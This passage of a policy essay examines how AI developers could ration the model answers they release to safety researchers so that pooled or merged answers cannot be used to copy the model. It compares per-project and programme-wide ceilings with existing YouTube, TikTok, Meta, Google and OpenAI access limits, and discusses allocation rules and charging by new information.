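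Giving the allowance to the institution would stop a university from getting more answers by splitting or repeating studies. A university with a lifetime budget of 100,000 answers would have the same total whether it ran two projects or 20, and people can't easily found another university to get another 100,000. But researchers at different universities could still pool their answers, and six universities could exceed the danger level of 500,000. Giving every institution the same budget would also favour small ones. A university with 300 researchers in the programme would have 333 answers for each of them, while an institute with five would have 20,000 each. Larger budgets for larger institutions would be fairer, but would leave fewer answers for everyone else.

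Finally, a third party can merge what separate projects publish. One round of eight projects yields at most 480,000 answers even if every team publishes everything, but a second round would take the merged set above 500,000. This can happen even when every project's ledger is correct.

### How existing programmes set the unit

| Programme | Who or what has the allowance | Main limit | Renewal | Does another team member add to it? |
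|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Data API | One API project | 10,000 units a day, plus 100 searches and 100 video uploads | Daily | No |
| TikTok research tools | One research team | 1,000 requests a day, returning up to 100,000 records | Daily | No |
| Meta Content Library | One researcher | 500,000 records in any seven days, with a separate 500,000 for comments | Continuous | Yes |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | One approved application | Up to $1,000 in credits | New application | No |

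YouTube, TikTok and Meta ration data about videos, posts and accounts. Their methods could transfer to AI models, although these limits aren't meant to prevent model copying.

YouTube resets its quota every midnight, Pacific time, so the company with three permitted projects can use 30,000 units a day indefinitely. TikTok also resets its quota daily. At 100,000 records a day, one team can collect 36.5 million in a year, so the shared quota limits how quickly the team works but doesn't usefully limit the total. For lists of followers, TikTok allows up to 2 million records a day. It says it can't grant exceptions to any of these limits, and researchers can only explain why a higher one would help.

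Meta's "query budget" works as a per-identity cap, so ten collaborators can retrieve 5 million records in a week, while one can retrieve 500,000. But according to its *Frequently asked questions*, Meta forbids researchers to download data they obtain through the library's API in its Secure Research Environment, an enclave where they analyse the data. Meta also deletes their data and files there on the first of each month. One researcher could therefore retrieve 26 million records in a year but hold at most about 2.5 million at any moment. Meta does this because people may since have removed or hidden their posts, not to limit accumulation, but an AI programme could still use the same arrangement in its own enclave.

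Google comes closest among AI developers to setting a limit above the project level. It counts Gemini API requests by project, but Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes a monthly spending cap for the whole billing account. The cap is $250 for Tier 1 and $2,000 for Tier 2. At ten cents per query, a Tier 1 customer can afford 2,500 queries a month however many projects they create. They can get more by opening another billing account or spending enough to reach the next tier.

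OpenAI's research credits come closer to a project budget because a reviewer approves the purpose and the credits don't renew automatically. But like Anthropic's grants, they subsidise a team's queries without capping them. None of these programmes combines a project allowance with a lifetime limit on the answers released.

### A ceiling for the whole programme

A programme-wide budget solves the splitting problem by adding one more check. Let rᵢ be the number of answers released to project i so far, bᵢ that project's budget, and B the ceiling for the programme. The programme releases another answer only if afterwards

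rᵢ ≤ bᵢ and r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B.

No group of participants can pool more than B programme answers, because the programme never releases more than B in total. The developer therefore doesn't need to know who is colluding, how many people might collude, or whether two applications are really one study. With B = 500,000, the programme can approve all 16 half-projects, but they can't collect 960,000 answers between them. A third party who merges everyone's published data also gets at most 500,000.

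The developer therefore no longer has to set individual allowances at θ/t, the danger level divided by the number of people who might cooperate. One study could have 200,000 answers as long as the others have no more than 300,000 in total. The project budgets still help share out the answers, but B protects against copying.

The guarantee covers only answers that the programme released. If five national institutes each test the same model under their own ceiling of 500,000 answers, people who work with all five could collect 2.5 million. Per-programme ceilings therefore have the same weakness as per-identity caps, and the developer needs one ceiling across all programmes.

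Copiers can also buy ordinary access or transcripts. If they can already get a million answers from the same model that way, capping the research programme does little to stop them. A cap is most useful when researchers get something that customers can't buy, such as an unreleased model, a version with fewer refusals, or the model's full reasoning. Even then, the developer should take the commercial answers into account when choosing B, because 200,000 examples of unsummarised reasoning might be enough to improve a copy already trained on millions of ordinary answers.

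The ceiling also eventually stops the research. A programme that releases 240,000 answers a year reaches 500,000 after 25 months. Researchers keep the old answers, so letting time pass doesn't make it safer to release more. Rogers and colleagues accept refreshing a privacy budget if the organisation also replaces the underlying data at similar intervals. An AI developer might likewise start a new budget for each new model. But much of what a student model learns from old answers also helps it imitate the new model. The developer could count each old answer as a fraction of a new one, perhaps half, though it would have to guess the right fraction.

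Once the programme reaches its ceiling, it can still allow work inside an enclave and release only summaries, such as the percentage of prompts that led to a harmful answer. This would let existing studies finish, but outsiders would find it harder to check the findings without seeing the model's answers.

### Who gets the answers

*Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) describes the same problem with a finite privacy budget, where a data set's managers must decide who gets access and in what order. It considers separate budgets for users or analyses as compromises, and suggests combining them with penalties for misconduct.

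First come, first served is the simplest rule, but early projects can use up nearly all of the budget. If 16 projects may each use 60,000 answers under a ceiling of 500,000, the first eight can take 480,000 and leave 20,000 for the other eight. Some of those teams could run out partway through a study.

Someone might exhaust the budget on purpose. *Big Bird* examines this risk in online advertising, where a shared privacy budget limits what all companies together can learn from one person's device. An attacker can register many web domains, which count as separate companies, and use up the budget so that honest companies can't measure anything, doing it slowly to avoid notice. The number of domains needed is roughly the shared budget divided by each company's budget. For the research programme, the same calculation is 500,000 divided by 60,000, so nine projects would be enough. Getting nine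 fraudulent proposals past reviewers is much harder than registering nine domains, but nine honest teams with large studies would also exhaust the budget.

The programme can protect approved studies by setting aside their full budgets at the start. If it reserves 60,000 answers for each of eight projects, only 20,000 remain for newcomers and requests for more. If each team then uses only 35,000 of its answers, 200,000 go unused while other researchers wait. A deadline for using them would return the remainder to the common pool. OpenAI's research credits expire after 12 months, and YouTube may reduce or remove a project's quota after 90 days without activity.

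Spreading approvals over time would also help. In a programme with four rounds a year, the developer could release enough queries in each round for two projects of 60,000 queries each. A researcher with a good idea in October would still have a chance of approval, though someone with an urgent safety question in January might have to wait.

Dividing a budget equally can be very wasteful, even though it looks fair. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) uses equal division as a benchmark for allocating one company's privacy budget among its experiments. With a budget of Γ and E experiments, each gets Γ/E. The paper's alternative also accounts for how much each experiment benefits from a larger budget, but the paper notes that the preferred amounts can add up to more than Γ.

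The difference could be large for research on AI models. Splitting a budget of 500,000 answers equally eight ways gives 62,500 each. A survey of how often a model refuses ordinary medical questions might need only 5,000. A search for a behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 answers needs about 150,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and with 62,500 it has a 29% chance of missing it. The programme should move answers from the survey to the search, but somebody has to judge what each study needs and whether it justifies leaving fewer answers for everyone else. A developer that makes these decisions alone could give too few answers to studies likely to embarrass it, so outside reviewers ought to have a say.

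Researchers can also make a budget last longer. The 2017 paper on confidential data describes a system in which they work first with synthetic data, artificial records that resemble the real ones, and use the privacy budget only to verify their findings. A team studying a restricted AI model could similarly develop its prompts on the commercial version or an open model. If only one in five prompts is useful, this could save up to four fifths of the budget. However, the preliminary tests would miss any behaviour that exists only in the restricted model.

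### Charging only for new information

Safety researchers often send the same prompt thousands of times to measure how frequently a model misbehaves. The 5,000th answer may matter for their statistics but teach a student model almost nothing. A budget that counted only new information would therefore allow researchers more answers without making copying easier.

Kesarwani and colleagues suggest pricing queries by how much of a model their users have extracted. One of their methods trains a decision tree on a user's queries and tests how well it sorts a set of examples S, for which the monitor knows the right classes. If the tree T sorts S into groups S₁, S₂ and so on, its information gain is

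IG(S, T) = H(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) H(Sₗ).

H is entropy, which measures how mixed the classes in a group are. Dividing the gain of the user's tree by that of the original tree gives the share the user has extracted.

For example, suppose S contains 50 loan applications that a bank accepts and 50 that it rejects, which gives it an entropy of one bit. If the user's tree sorts them into two groups of 50, each 90% correct, about 0.47 bits of entropy remain in each group, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the original tree sorts all 100 applications correctly, its gain is one bit, and the user has extracted about 53% of it. A developer could count each increase in this percentage against the user's budget, and a query that didn't raise it would use none of the budget. The developer could also calculate the percentage for everyone's queries together and cap it for the whole programme.

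Kesarwani and colleagues tested this only on decision trees and left neural networks to future work. The direct equivalent for a language model would be to train a student model on the released answers and measure how much it improves. That would be expensive to repeat after every batch, and the result would depend on the choice of student and test. For example, chemistry answers might greatly improve the student's chemistry but add nothing to its score on a maths test. If two researchers ran the same benchmark, all the new information would count against the first one's budget and almost nothing against the second's, so each would have a reason to let the other go first.

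Comparing the texts would take less computation, but similar wording is a poor guide to what a student model can learn. Two correct proofs may share few words, and two almost identical solutions may differ in the one step that makes a hard problem solvable. A copier could look for queries that the measure wrongly counts as repeats and collect their answers while using less of the budget.

Deducting a fixed number of units for each kind of request would be easier to administer. YouTube already does this. Listing a channel's details uses one unit, updating them uses 50, and adding captions uses 400. An AI programme could deduct fewer units for a one-word answer than for a full solution, and fewer for repeats of the same prompt. Suppose a team sends 20 prompts 5,000 times each, for 100,000 answers in total. If the first answer to each prompt uses one unit and every repeat uses a tenth of a unit,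 the team uses 10,018 units instead of 100,000.

Researchers could calculate such a charge before their study, but the developer would have to set the discount cautiously. If each repeat counts as a tenth of a unit, users could get almost 5 million answers under a ceiling of 500,000 units. A copier can also exploit repeats by asking the same hard problem many times and keeping the best answer. The discount is therefore safer for short answers to a fixed set of test questions than for long solutions.

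### Why a ceiling doesn't suit a commercial service

A ceiling on total answers can protect a model without shutting out honest users only if those users together need fewer answers than a copier does. If a copier needs 500,000 answers, eight research projects that together need 480,000 fit under the ceiling. A service with a million customers does not, because the same ceiling would allow only one answer for every two customers. At ten cents an answer, the developer would have to stop selling after earning $50,000.

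If the developer set the ceiling high enough for normal business, a copier could take 500,000 answers without coming near it. A low ceiling would invite sabotage. If it were 500,000 answers, a single customer sending 4,000 requests a minute could use it up in just over two hours and lock everyone else out.

Even a programme for researchers can be too large for a shared budget or project budgets to work well. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a programme that lets each academic invite four collaborators from their own institution. A ceiling of 500,000 answers for the whole programme would allow five per academic, or one per person if every academic invited four collaborators. OpenAI would also need to review an enormous number of proposals to set a budget for each project. If a programme has only a few dozen researchers, a small committee can read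 every proposal, ask about earlier studies and notice when two applications describe the same work.
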